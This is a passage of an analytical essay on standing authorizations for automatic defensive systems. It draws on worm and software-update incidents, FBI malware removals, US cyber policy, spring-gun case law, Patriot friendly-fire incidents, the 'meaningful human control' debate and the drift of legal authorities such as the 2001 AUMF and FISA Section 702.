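In August 2003 a worm called Blaster spread through a flaw in Microsoft Windows. About a week later another worm, Welchia, began using the same flaw to break into computers and fix them. It deleted Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's patch, restarted the computer and looked for others to repair.

Welchia searched for other computers by sending a stream of short messages to other addresses and seeing which answered. If a thousand infected computers each sent 300 messages a second, a network would have to carry 300,000 a second. Such traffic overwhelmed many networks. The worm disrupted Air Canada's check-in systems and slowed the internal network of the US Navy and Marine Corps.

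Welchia had some features of a careful standing authorization. Its response was specific, and it had an expiry date, since the worm would delete itself once the year changed to 2004. But no owner had agreed to the repair, and the worm installed the patch even for an organization that had postponed it because it would break an important program. Nobody could recall the worm, and although its author had limited how long it could run, he or she had not adequately limited how much traffic it could create.

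### CrowdStrike: a channel approved in general

The security company CrowdStrike had its customers' permission to run its Falcon software deep inside Windows, where it can stop malicious programs. Falcon regularly receives new detection rules over the internet. On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a rule file that caused Falcon to read memory it should not have, which crashed Windows. The program that checked the file had passed it because of a separate bug.

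CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then, Microsoft estimated, about 8.5 million computers had crashed, disrupting airlines, hospitals and banks around the world. The update could be reversed remotely only on computers that still worked. Many crashed again whenever they started, so they could not receive the correction, and technicians had to repair them one at a time, often by hand.

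Customers could choose to run an older version of the Falcon program while others tried the newest one, but that setting did not cover the detection rules, which went to everyone at once. A cautious customer might reasonably have believed that the setting limited all automatic changes.

CrowdStrike had good reason to send out the rules quickly, since new attacks can spread within hours, but few updates are so urgent that every computer needs them in the same minute. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1 percent of the affected computers and watched them for 78 minutes, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The other 99 percent would have waited a little over an hour for protection. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases and given customers more control over when they receive new rules.

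### Court-approved removal of malware

With a judge's permission, the FBI has also changed software on computers whose owners had not asked it to. In early 2021, hackers broke into servers running Microsoft Exchange, an email program, and planted web shells, small scripts that let them return later. US agencies published a warning on March 10, but according to the FBI, hundreds of web shells were still on US servers at the end of the month.

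A federal court then authorized the FBI to copy the remaining web shells as evidence and remove them. According to the law firm Hunton, the FBI sent a command through each web shell designed to make the server delete only that script. The Justice Department warned that owners might still have to patch the program and expel the hackers from their networks. The FBI notified owners only after the operation, emailing those it could identify and asking internet providers to contact the others.

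The operation to remove PlugX, malware that the US government linked to hackers backed by China, was larger and slower. Working with the French authorities and Sekoia, the FBI tested the deletion command to make sure it would not disturb a computer's legitimate functions or collect its contents. According to the Justice Department, the first of nine warrants came in August 2024 and the last expired on January 3, 2025. The operation cleaned about 4,258 US computers and networks, and the FBI notified their owners through their internet providers. The Record reports that the public did not hear of the operation until January.

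In both operations, as with Welchia, an outsider entered other people's computers to remove malware. But the FBI's response was much narrower and did not spread from one machine to the next. In the PlugX operation, investigators also had to renew their permission with a judge about every two weeks. Deleting the malware is permanent but does little harm, because an owner is unlikely to want it back.

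Both operations were slow. The Exchange operation came 34 days after the public warning. The FBI spent months identifying infected US computers before deleting PlugX, so faster court approval would not have saved much time. Weeks of preparation are acceptable for malware that sits quietly on a computer, though hackers could have used the Exchange web shells throughout March 2021. A response that takes weeks to prepare would be useless against a worm that spreads in hours.

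### Who may authorize operations abroad

A US company cannot legally break into a thief's server to retrieve stolen data, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids accessing other people's computers without authorization. The government can authorize such operations, and since 2018 the White House has delegated some of that power to officials outside the White House.

A 2012 directive from President Barack Obama reportedly required several agencies to agree to significant cyber operations. In 2018 President Donald Trump replaced it with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), which remains classified. The Pentagon's general counsel has said that it lets the president delegate "well-defined authorities" to the defense secretary for time-sensitive military operations in cyberspace. A related law passed that year lets the military take "appropriate and proportional action"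 in foreign cyberspace in response to "an active, systematic, and ongoing campaign of attacks" by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). The law works as a standing authorization, but officials must still judge when a series of intrusions has become a campaign.

*President Biden's Policy Changes for Offensive Cyber Operations* (Lin, 2022) defends delegating some authority over cyber operations by contrasting them with nuclear weapons. Any nuclear use could escalate, so the president should decide. Most cyber operations have small effects that the attacker can adjust, so requiring presidential approval for each one makes little sense. Lin would still require presidential approval for any operation that could affect an adversary's nuclear command system. That limit is sensible for people, but a defensive AI could follow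 it only if it knew which computers support nuclear command, and states keep that secret.

Lin also argues that the government should be clearer about which decisions stay with the president. Even Congress waited more than 17 months to see NSPM-13, according to MeriTalk, although Representative Jim Langevin said that reading it made him more confident in the checks. CyberScoop reported that the Biden administration began reviewing the policy in 2022. Previously, the Pentagon could go ahead with an operation over the State Department's objections without explaining itself or telling the White House. Under one reported change, it would have to keep both informed of its reasons.

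NSPM-13 delegates decisions to people, which does not by itself mean those people may delegate them to software. Directive 3000.09 does not resolve this, because it excludes cyberspace capabilities.

Most recently, the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a presidential memorandum of August 12, created a program in which approved US companies may spy on or disrupt foreign criminal groups' computers. The law firm Wiley stresses in *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime* (2026) that the memorandum does not let companies strike back on their own. Two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security, must coordinate on every operation, and the company needs written approval before it acts. The directors may not approve anything likely to kill or seriously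 injure someone or to amount to a use of force under international law. A company that finds it has exceeded the approved limits, for example by hitting a computer in the United States, must stop and report it immediately.

These rules make the program nearly the opposite of a standing authorization, since someone has to approve each operation. But in every case, officials are to treat a foreign group as independent of its government unless "clear intelligence" shows otherwise. This assumption makes approval easier even when a state is hiding close ties to criminal hackers, as some do. The company could then end up attacking part of a foreign government, which might see the operation as an attack by the United States.

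The program also gives companies a reason to find more threats, because they may collect information from clients and use it to propose operations. CyberScoop reported that Jason Kitka, a former official at US Cyber Command, called it "a perpetual motion machine for billable threats". Others doubt that the most capable companies will join. Bailey (2026), in *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, expects their executives to avoid operations with poorly defined legal and practical risks. *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that in mid-October the government was preparing to appoint the program's leaders but had not settled how to pay or protect the companies.

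## Whether approving a rule counts as approving each response under it

Officials approve every operation under the White House program for disrupting foreign criminals' computers. By contrast, a head of security who signs a blocking rule approves thousands of blocks at once, without knowing whom they will affect. Defenders of standing authorizations argue that each block is still the head of security's own decision. If they are right, a defensive AI can act in a fraction of a second with full human authority.

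### The argument for legitimacy

The argument has four premises:

1. Someone with the right to decide adopts the rule after careful thought.
2. The rule settles what happens in each case it covers.
3. The machine applies the rule faithfully.
4. The person who adopted the rule can foresee the range of cases, can revoke the rule, and answers for the results.

The conclusion is that each response carries that person's authority, even though he or she never considered the particular case.

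Governments already rely on this reasoning. A speed camera can photograph a car and a computer can issue the fine before any official reviews it. Few drivers would say the fine lacks authority, because a legislature set the speed limit and a court will hear an appeal.

Devitt defends advance control directives by pointing out that responsibility can last a long time. Someone who plants a garden feels responsible for the harvest six months later. A commander can likewise be responsible for what a machine does after it loses contact, provided that, when signing the directive, the commander was free to decide, knew enough and was capable of judging. Devitt takes the standard for "knew enough" from medicine, where a patient's directive carries less weight if it follows a single conversation, and misleading information can undermine its validity. By the same standard, a commander whose staff concealed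 the machine's weaknesses has not really authorized what it does.

This makes the premise about careful thought hard to satisfy. Devitt expects lawyers, engineers and simulation experts to work through scenarios with the commander. The commander must also decide when the machine should do nothing, for example whether an uncrewed vessel should help civilians on a stranded boat if that would reveal its position. Senior commanders would have to understand the main decision points in every directive below them.

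*A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, argues more broadly that people always control autonomous weapons, because they design them, give them their missions, and decide when and where to use them. Deveraux argues that when a trained and certified staff has planned a lawful attack, their planning supplies the human judgment needed to launch the weapon. The proposed policy would also require a checklist of restrictions for each mission, along with mishap investigations and a mishap database like those used in aviation. Deveraux warns against keeping the power to launch at unnecessarily high levels of command.

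The claim that people are *always* in control applies to every landmine, including those that later killed farmers, because somebody designed, assigned and placed each one. The claim therefore can't distinguish a careful authorization from a reckless one. Deveraux's requirements for training, restrictions and investigation make that distinction, so they support legitimacy better.

### Decisions that people may have to make themselves

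The right to make a decision does not always include the right to make it by rule. A juror, for example, may not settle on a verdict before the trial, however carefully they have thought about crimes of that kind.

Phillips (2021) argues in *The Automation of Authority* that starting a war may be such a decision. Phillips imagines a state that has deployed autonomous weapons in peacetime with no particular objective. The system detects a real and imminent threat from an armed group abroad, determines that diplomacy can't stop it, and attacks, sparing civilians wherever possible. The government learns of the attack only when it is under way. The system has worked as well as its designers could hope, but Phillips asks, "Who went to war here?" In just war theory, only a proper authority, usually a state that represents its citizens, may start a war.

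Phillips argues that the people in whose name a war is fought are entitled to veto it, and that here they never get the chance. Phillips offers this as a reply to the objection that the state authorized the war when it deployed the system. The veto is also useful because a public's refusal to support a war is evidence that the war is unjust. Phillips also considers the opposite view, drawing on the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh, who thinks machines could enforce the law without bias. On this view, if a war meets every other requirement of justice, perhaps it should not matter who starts it. Phillips leaves open whether the law should change to allow this.

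The objection is strong against the system in Phillips's example, which picks the enemy, the occasion and the method, and which nobody can stop. It is much weaker against a ship's gun that shoots down missiles, because the attacker has already begun the fighting and a legislature can debate the rule beforehand. An automatic counterattack on another country's territory is closer to Phillips's example, since it could start a war that citizens had no chance to refuse.

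Others object to delegating any decision to kill. The philosopher Peter Asaro wrote in 2012 that whoever verifies a target and initiates lethal force must be trained, well informed and accountable, and must have enough time to deliberate. Devitt quotes this requirement and tries to meet it by having people deliberate in advance. This gives them enough time, but they can't verify a target that has not yet appeared. The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed in 2021 to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and to require effective supervision and timely deactivation for other autonomous weapons. A gun used against missiles could satisfy that proposal, but the Patriot system was also being used against missiles when it killed three airmen.

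Defenders of delegation can reply that refusing to delegate is also a decision made in advance. If a navy bans automatic fire, it accepts that some crews will die because nobody had time to approve a shot. This is a good reply when the timing inequality rules out asking someone, but it doesn't support automatic fire against a slow, lone aircraft that a crew has a minute to examine.

### Cases that nobody foresaw

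No rule settles every case correctly, because the people who write it can't foresee everything. Devitt gives the example of Goose Green in the 1982 Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led to disaster for British forces. A machine under a directive has to follow such a plan even where a human commander could depart from it. A vaguer trigger would cover more situations, but only by leaving the decision to the machine.

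Defenders answer that an authorizer needs to foresee only the range of cases. Legislators do not foresee each driver who will pass a speed camera. In Devitt's scheme, the machine also checks for differences between its surroundings and the conditions described in the directive. Designers could make it stop or ask for instructions when it finds any. For example, a commander's authorization for the open ocean would no longer apply once the machine's position showed that it had entered a harbor.

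That works for changes the machine can measure. The company's apparent data leak at 2 a.m. was a backup going to a new provider, but no sensor recorded that. The head of security could still foresee that *some* harmless transfer would look like a theft, and so limited the response to two one-hour blocks. An authorizer can therefore take responsibility for unforeseen cases by limiting the worst that can happen in them, but only if that worst outcome is tolerable.

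### Misclassified cases

A machine can apply a rule correctly and still hit something that the people who approved the rule wanted to spare. In 2003, a Patriot system shot down a British Tornado that met its criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The people who approved those criteria had authorized firing at anything that met them, but they had not approved shooting at a British plane.

One reply is that the people who approved the rule knew every sensor makes mistakes and accepted the risk. Suppose 1 percent of the responses under a rule will hit the wrong target. Someone who approves a rule that will produce 1,000 responses should expect about ten wrong ones, and after 69 responses, at least one error is more likely than not. Approving a rule is therefore more serious than approving any one response under it, because the authorizer is almost certain to harm somebody innocent.

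Whether anyone may accept the mistakes expected under a rule depends on the harm they would cause. A head of security can accept ten mistaken blocks in 1,000, apologize to the customers and compensate them, but a commander could not accept ten airliners shot down by mistake on the same terms.

The word "authority" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a response belongs to the authorizer, who must then answer for it, or that the authorizer had a right to do it. If the four premises hold, they establish that the response belongs to the authorizer, but not that shooting down a friendly plane was permissible. Careful deliberation can excuse the person who approved the rule from blame, but the airmen had still done nothing to lose their right not to be attacked.

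### Permissions the public cannot see

The power to revoke a rule is useful only to someone who knows the rule exists and how it is working. American voters could not object to Eisenhower's nuclear instructions because they stayed secret for four decades. Secrecy also makes it harder to learn from errors. If the public hears about a mistaken attack but not about the rule behind it, the attack looks like one person's misjudgment, and the rule can cause another mistaken attack.

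Governments have a reasonable case for some secrecy, since an enemy who knows the trigger can stay below it or set it off on purpose. But this justifies hiding only the details an enemy could exploit. A government could publish who may authorize automatic responses, what those responses are and what they may never target, while showing the exact thresholds only to a legislative committee or a court. The people most at risk may be foreigners, such as airline crews, who can't vote to revoke the rule. A published warning about where and when it applies would at least let them keep away.

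### Spring guns

Courts have ruled on spring guns for two centuries. These are firearms that go off when someone opens a door or touches a wire. The owner decides in advance that whoever does so will be shot.

English judges at first allowed spring guns if the owner gave warning. In *Ilott v. Wilkes* (1820), as recounted in the American decision *Johnson v. Patterson* (1840), a man gathering nuts stepped on a wire in a wood with nine or ten hidden guns. He lost his claim because he had known that guns were there, although the court accepted that the landowner, if present, could not have used a dangerous weapon against him. Parliament banned most spring guns in 1827.

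The accident behind *Bird v Holbrook* (1828) happened before spring guns were banned. Holbrook grew expensive tulips in a walled garden, and after a theft he set a spring gun there without posting a warning. The gun wounded Bird when he went in to retrieve a stray peafowl. Bird sued and won. Burrough, one of the judges, said that "no man can do indirectly that which he is forbidden to do directly," and pointed out that Holbrook could not even have detained Bird if Holbrook had been there himself.

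The best-known American decision is the Iowa Supreme Court's *Katko v. Briney* (1971). Edward and Bertha Briney owned an empty farmhouse that intruders had been breaking into for ten years. In June 1967 they tied a shotgun to a bed and ran a wire from its trigger to the bedroom door. Edward first aimed it at stomach height but lowered it at his wife's suggestion. A month later Marvin Katko, who had come to steal old bottles and fruit jars, opened the door, and the shot destroyed much of his lower leg. A jury awarded him $20,000 in compensation and $10,000 in punitive damages, and the court upheld the verdict.

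The Supreme Court of Iowa relied on the principle that landowners may not use a device to do what they could not do in person. Since they may not shoot a thief merely to save some jars, they may not set a gun to do it. According to the authorities that the court quoted, a warning makes no difference, which rejects the reasoning of 1820. One judge dissented, arguing that the jury should have considered whether the Brineys meant to injure anyone or only to frighten them. Iowa has since made it a crime to set a spring gun or trap that can cause serious injury (Iowa Code, *Spring guns and traps*, 2017). Owners still set spring guns, and *Illinois Man Convicted Of First Degree Murder In Use Of Spring Gun* (Turley, 2019) describes a man who rigged a shotgun to his shed door after several thefts and killed a neighbor, despite keep-out signs.

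A spring gun also fires regardless of who sets it off or why. Bohlen and Burns (1926) point out in *The Privilege to Protect Property by Dangerous Barriers and Mechanical Devices* that a guard, unlike a device, can distinguish a lawful visitor from an intruder, choose how much force to use, and give a warning at the moment it is needed. In cases cited in the Iowa decision, a policeman was killed when he opened the unlocked door of a shoe repair shop, and a boy was killed at the window of a chili stand. In *People v. Ceballos* (1974), California's highest court added that an owner who is present, unlike a spring gun, may realize that deadly force is unnecessary.

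The law is much more lenient about barbed wire and broken glass on walls, although they injure people just as indiscriminately. Bohlen and Burns explain that the injuries are usually slight, most people can see the barrier or know to expect it, and lawful visitors rarely climb over walls. Knowing the barrier is there also keeps most trespassers out, so they don't get hurt. If an owner deliberately keeps an unusual device secret, it can't deter anyone, which suggests that the owner partly wants to injure people.

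These principles work well for automatic defenses. A company may let software block traffic on its own network because it may block that traffic by hand, but it may not let software break into a thief's computer because it may not do that itself. A warship's captain may shoot down an incoming missile, so an automatic mode may too, but only where the machine is unlikely to mistake something else for a missile. A temporary block is like barbed wire because its mistakes do limited harm. An automatic gun near a civilian air route, like the shotgun in the farmhouse, could kill someone by mistake.

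Better sensors would remove some of these objections. Meyerowitz (2019), in *The Spring Shotgun Case, and What it Tells Us About Security Robots*, asks what the Iowa decision means for machines that guard property. A robot with cameras and a loudspeaker might recognize a policeman, warn a trespasser and start with the mildest response. But even if it correctly identified Katko as a thief, it would have no more right to shoot him to protect some jars than the Brineys did.

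The analogy has limits, because the laws of war allow soldiers to risk some harm to civilians that a farmer may not impose on trespassers. But the cases bear directly on the legitimacy argument, because the judges accepted that setting the gun counted as firing it. The Iowa court quoted the US Supreme Court's view that such an injury is "no more justified than if he had held the gun and fired it." The Brineys had deliberated, chosen the trigger, limited the force and could have dismantled the gun at any time. All this made them responsible for the shot, so they had to pay damages.

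### Automatic penalties

Some philosophers have argued that automatic devices should face fewer limits than this. In *The Doomsday Machine*, Alexander (1980) separates two purposes of punishment: giving wrongdoers what they deserve and preventing people from violating others' rights. What wrongdoers deserve limits how severe a punishment may be. But Alexander argues that preventive penalties are more like locking a door or putting valuables in a safe, and the justification for those precautions does not depend on what thieves deserve.

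The title refers to an imaginary machine that detects every deliberate violation of rights, never makes a mistake, and kills the violator, however minor the wrong. Everyone knows about the machine in advance and can stay safe by respecting other people's rights, just as anyone can avoid drowning in a moat by not trying to swim to the castle. If the moat is permissible, it is hard to say what is wrong with the machine. Alexander therefore suggests reconsidering whether prevention has to be proportionate.

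The Iowa court would answer that a thief's life is worth more than the property, whether or not the thief had a warning or could have stayed away. Alexander himself later showed that a warning can justify little by itself. *Consent, punishment, and proportionality* (Alexander, 1986) criticizes the theory that people who knowingly break a law consent to the penalty. If consent were enough, any penalty the offender knew about would be legitimate, including death for a trivial offense.

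Nino (1986), replying to examples of this kind, argues that a thief who sets off a deadly trap has caused his own death. On this view, the cause of a harm is the last voluntary act before it. That act is the defender's when someone stabs an attacker in self-defense, but the thief's when a trap kills a thief. The argument would fit an automatic defense, since an enemy who launches a missile at a ship acts after the captain has switched the gun on. It does not work for misclassified targets. The Tornado's crew were flying home and did not know that they matched a trigger, so they did not meaningfully choose to set it off, and responsibility goes back to the people who set up the system.

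Warren Quinn's *The Right to Threaten and the Right to Punish* (1985) addresses whether permission to set up a penalty extends to carrying it out. Quinn imagines devices that automatically punish people who commit serious wrongs. People may switch them on for protection, because the prospect of punishment deters attacks, much as they may put up a dangerous fence. In the simplest version, nobody makes any choice after that. Quinn argues that if switching the devices on was permissible, so are the punishments that follow, even though each one comes too late to prevent the crime. He then argues that punishment by people rests on the same right to make a real threat.

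Others think that a threat should be judged separately from its execution. Gregory Kavka's *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978) argues that it can be right to intend a nuclear retaliation that it would be wrong to carry out, because the intention may prevent a war while the retaliation would only kill people. A machine that retaliates automatically ties the two together, because it leaves nobody to reconsider. But if the machine would foreseeably do terrible things, that is a reason not to switch it on, which the designers must weigh against the attacks they hope to deter.

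The law can also allow someone to set up a device without excusing everything the device later does. In *State v. Moore* (1863), a Connecticut court said that setting spring guns on one's own land was not unlawful in itself, but that the owner might be responsible for the injuries they caused.

For defensive systems, Quinn's argument is most persuasive when the response hits an actual attacker, does proportionate harm, and follows a trigger that was reasonable to set. It is of little help with errors. It also applies less well to a supervised system, because a supervisor who can revoke the authorization has new decisions to make. Suppose a captain has properly switched on an automatic mode and then sees that the approaching contact is an airliner. The captain can no longer rely on the earlier permission, because letting the system fire would be a new decision, made with better information,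 and it would be wrong.

### Tracking and tracing

Critics of autonomous weapons often demand "meaningful human control", a phrase that diplomats have used for years without agreeing on what it requires. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it a precise form in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They set two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
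- **Tracing:** its results can be traced to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and recognizes his or her own responsibility for its effects.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each response, so a standing authorization can satisfy both. If a person does approve each response but clicks without thinking, the approval can fail to meet either condition. Even if we assume the machine applies its rule faithfully, it may not track reasons. Tracking requires its behavior to change when those reasons call for something different, and the rule may not allow for that.

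The block on the leaking server is an example of a reversible response. The head of security wanted to stop thefts without interrupting the business, so the software alone failed to track the reason for the rule when it blocked a harmless backup. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the tracking condition to people and institutions as well as machines. The limit on repeated blocks brought in an analyst who recognized the mistake, so the arrangement as a whole tracked the head of security's reasons after a short delay. The tracing condition is easily met, because the head of security chose the response, understood how it could go wrong and answers for it.

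The commanders of the Patriot battery that killed Lieutenant Nathan White in April 2003 wanted to destroy Iraqi missiles and protect their own aircraft, but nothing in the arrangement corrected the false missile track before he died. The kind of delay that preserved tracking in the server case did not help here. Tracing is also doubtful, since the officer who readied the launchers did not expect them to fire. Other people designed the displays, trained the crews and kept the automatic mode, but it is not clear that any of them understood how those choices would combine, so perhaps nobody who contributed to White's death met the tracing condition.

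A lethal response can meet the conditions in better circumstances. If a Phalanx gun fires at a missile over empty sea, the missile's speed and direction are good evidence of an attack, and a captain who has trained with the gun knows what it will do. The same gun would not track the captain's reasons in an exercise where a friendly plane towed the target. The conditions therefore apply to a particular use of a machine, and an authorizer has to check them again whenever the surroundings change.

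Neither condition covers who had the right to decide. A criminal with no right to use force could meet both by building a weapon that responded perfectly to his reasons and admitting full responsibility for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain how people can control a machine and answer for it, but the authority to use force has to come from elsewhere, usually from law and public institutions.

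### What people in nine countries accept

Public approval might seem to supply that authority. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports an online survey that the polling company Ipsos carried out in January 2026, with 1,000 respondents each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The uses varied in whether they involved lethal force and in how much they left to the machine.

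| What is left to the AI | Non-lethal use | Lethal use |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis that supports a decision | Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | Identifying possible targets for future air strikes |
| Advice that a person acts on | Recommending safe evacuation routes | Suggesting attack options during combat |
| Action without a person | Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | A defense system that detects and destroys enemy units |

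Respondents in every country preferred the non-lethal uses to the lethal ones, by a wider margin in Europe than in China and Taiwan. The fully automatic lethal system was the least popular use everywhere, but its average rating fell below the midpoint of the scale only in Britain (3.89 against a midpoint of 4, though the paper gives the midpoint as 3.5 in one place). Automation reduced support much more for lethal uses than for non-lethal ones. Since the question described the system as defensive, Jungherr and colleagues expect principled objections to matter even more for an offensive one.

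The strongest predictor of support across all six uses was a belief that AI benefits society. Each extra point on that scale went with 0.45 points more support, compared with 0.17 for more hawkish views on military force. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions had almost no connection with support for the six uses as a group, but it did predict lower support for the fully automatic lethal system. People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. They may think it is dangerous to leave a powerful technology to rivals, but a survey taken at one moment can't confirm this. Only about 5 percent of the variation in support was between countries, so views differed far more within countries than between them.

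The results suggest that a government could adopt some automatic defenses without provoking general public opposition, but they do not make any particular authorization legitimate. Respondents rated one-sentence descriptions that did not include error rates, limits, who would give the permission or how it could be withdrawn. A person could approve of "a defense system" and still reject the Patriot's settings of 2003. Respondents' answers also depended heavily on how useful they find AI in general, which has no bearing on whether an official has the right to authorize a lethal response.

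The survey also left out many of the people such systems put at risk. It included no country at war on its own soil, such as Ukraine, and a majority in one country can't consent on behalf of a foreign airliner's passengers. Even a unanimous public could not have given the Brineys the right to shoot a man to protect some jars, because the public had no such right to give. Public opinion has a more limited role in legitimacy, which is that people who know a rule exists can object to it through elections, legislatures and courts, and officials then have to defend or change it. A favorable poll can't replace that process, and a lawful, carefully limited defense isn't illegitimate just because it is unpopular.

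## How standing authorizations widen over time

Approving a rule can cover the responses made under it only while the rule stays as approved. Over the years, people often come to do more under an authorization than its authors decided to allow. This drift can happen in four ways.

| What changes | How it happens | Who tends to gain |
|---|---|---|
| The text | Officials or lawmakers amend it, comparing each draft with the previous version instead of the original | Whoever proposes the amendment |
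| The interpretation | Lawyers stretch a word to cover a new case, which becomes a precedent for the next | Officials who want to act, and lawmakers who would rather not vote |
| The practice | People find shortcuts that work and teach them to newcomers | The people doing the work, who save time |
| The world | The same words come to cover more cases | Often nobody in particular, so nobody notices |

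Widening is easiest to see when it comes from an amendment, because anyone can compare the old and new texts, as with the Pentagon's wider exemption for defensive weapons in Directive 3000.09. But small amendments add up, and five that each widen a permission by 20 percent make it about two and a half times as wide as the original. An authorization can also widen because circumstances change while its text stays the same, which leaves no new version to compare. For example, rising share prices made the first US market circuit breaker more than twice as sensitive.

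### From the September 11 attackers to the Islamic State

A week after the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush signed the Authorization for Use of Military Force. It let the president use force against those he determined had "planned, authorized, committed, or aided" the attacks, or had harbored those responsible. The White House had asked for power to prevent any future terrorism or aggression against the United States, but Congress refused. Senator Trent Lott, the Republican leader, thought the final text was "tight enough" to protect constitutional limits, according to The Nation's *2 Decades of Military Force Got Us Nowhere*.

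The law does not mention "associated forces". That phrase came into use in 2004, when the Pentagon had to define whom it could hold in the prison at Guantánamo Bay and included members of forces associated with al-Qaeda or the Taliban that were fighting the United States or its partners. When prisoners challenged their detention, federal judges largely accepted the definition. According to Crisis Group, an organization that works to prevent wars, the Obama administration then used theories from those cases to justify lethal operations against al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula, based in Yemen, and al-Shabaab in Somalia.

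Each step was small, but the consequences of a mistake became much more serious. A prisoner who never belonged to an associated force can ask a judge to release him, an option the target of a missile strike doesn't have. By the error-cost formula, using the phrase "associated forces" to justify killing required much stronger evidence than using it to justify detention, the purpose for which lawyers had developed it.

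Applying the 2001 law to the Islamic State stretched it further. The group had grown out of al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq, but al-Qaeda's leaders disowned it in February 2014, months before US bombing began. Administration lawyers argued that the law had covered the group when it was part of al-Qaeda and still did after the split.

By December 2016, the government's public list of covered groups had eight entries, some covering several groups. Stephanie Savell of Brown University's Costs of War project counted 22 countries where the government had formally invoked the 2001 law, The Nation reports. Her count includes detention and support for partner forces, so it is not a count of wars. In December 2025, Congress repealed the 1991 and 2002 authorizations for war against Iraq but left the 2001 law, which has no expiry date, in force.

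Presidents gained the power to fight new enemies without asking Congress again. Members of Congress also benefited, because they avoided a vote they might later regret. In February 2015, Obama asked for a separate authorization against the Islamic State, but neither chamber voted on his draft, and the bombing continued under the 2001 law.

An expiry date might not have helped. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Jimmy Carter declared one in November 1979, after Iranian students took American diplomats hostage. The hostages came home in January 1981, but every later president has renewed the emergency, which supports sanctions on Iran. Renewal takes only a short notice from the president, whose own powers would otherwise lapse. The act also requires Congress to consider every six months whether to end each emergency, but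 for decades Congress hardly ever did. The president can also veto a vote to end an emergency, as Donald Trump did twice in 2019 over his emergency at the Mexican border.

### The Black Hawk shootdown

Practice can drift even when nobody reinterprets the rules. Scott Snook, a US Army officer and organizational scholar, studied such a case in *Friendly Fire* (2000). On April 14, 1994, two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The United States and its allies had banned Iraqi flights in the area, and a US radar plane was overhead to track aircraft.

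| Written rule | What people had come to do | Effect that morning |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the zone before fighters have checked it | Helicopters flew in early, because their work on the ground could not wait | The F-15 pilots expected no friendly aircraft |
| Aircraft in the zone use its own radio frequency | Helicopters stayed on the frequency for flights outside it, since they usually made short trips | The Black Hawk crews could not hear the F-15s |
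| Aircraft change their identification code at the border | Army crews kept one code throughout, and nobody corrected them | The F-15s' first identification check failed |
| The radar plane tracks everyone in the zone | Controllers paid little attention to helicopters, which often landed or vanished behind mountains | Nobody warned the F-15 pilots |

The lead F-15 pilot found the helicopters on his radar and asked the radar plane about them, but its controller reported nothing there. A second identification code produced only a brief response. Both pilots then flew past to identify the helicopters by sight. The Black Hawks carried large external fuel tanks, and the lead pilot mistook the helicopters for Iraqi Hinds, which are Soviet-made attack helicopters with stubby wings. The other pilot said only that he saw two aircraft, but the lead pilot took this as agreement that they were Hinds.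 The pilots fired about eight minutes after the first radar contact.

Snook calls the process behind this "practical drift". The rules were written for days when all the groups depended on each other. On most days they didn't, so the rules seemed needlessly strict, and each group adjusted them to suit its own work. Nothing bad happened, so the adjustments became normal. When the groups suddenly did depend on each other, each assumed the others were still following the written rules. The F-15 pilots expected an empty sky because they didn't know the helicopter crews had stopped waiting for them.

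The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a related process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Engineers knew that hot gas sometimes damaged the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets. Each time a shuttle returned safely, they became more willing to accept the damage, until a seal failed in January 1986 and seven astronauts died. Vaughan calls this the "normalization of deviance". The shuttle's 24 earlier flights without such a disaster were weak evidence of safety. Even if the chance of disaster had been 12 percent per flight, 24 successes in a row would occur about one time in 20.

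The shuttle engineers knew about the seals and kept records of their decisions, so an outsider could have read the files and challenged those decisions. In Iraq the files contained the correct rules, so to find a problem, an outsider would have had to compare those rules with what the crews actually did.

### A surveillance law with an expiry date and a yearly court review

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has had far more checks. Congress enacted it in 2008 with an expiry date. It let US agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American communications companies without a court order for each target. A special court instead approves the procedures for up to a year at a time. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) quotes a government estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025, nearly four times the 89,138 the government reported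 for 2013. The law never capped the number, so the program could grow this much without an amendment.

The agencies also collect the messages of Americans who communicate with a target. FBI staff may search for an American's name only if specific facts suggest that the search will find foreign intelligence. For several years Justice Department auditors found few serious problems. From about 2016 they found a growing number of improper searches, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025). Many staff misunderstood the legal standard, and with a bulk search tool one mistake could produce thousands of improper searches. The FBI's systems also included Section 702 data in searches by default, so some staff searched it without knowing. Like the helicopters' early flights, this default was sensible when considered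 alone, because the designers feared that staff might otherwise miss a threat.

Siddiqui (2023), in *FBI misused intelligence database in 278,000 searches, court says*, reported that the court's total covered several years. The FBI improperly searched for information on people arrested during the 2020 protests, suspects in the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

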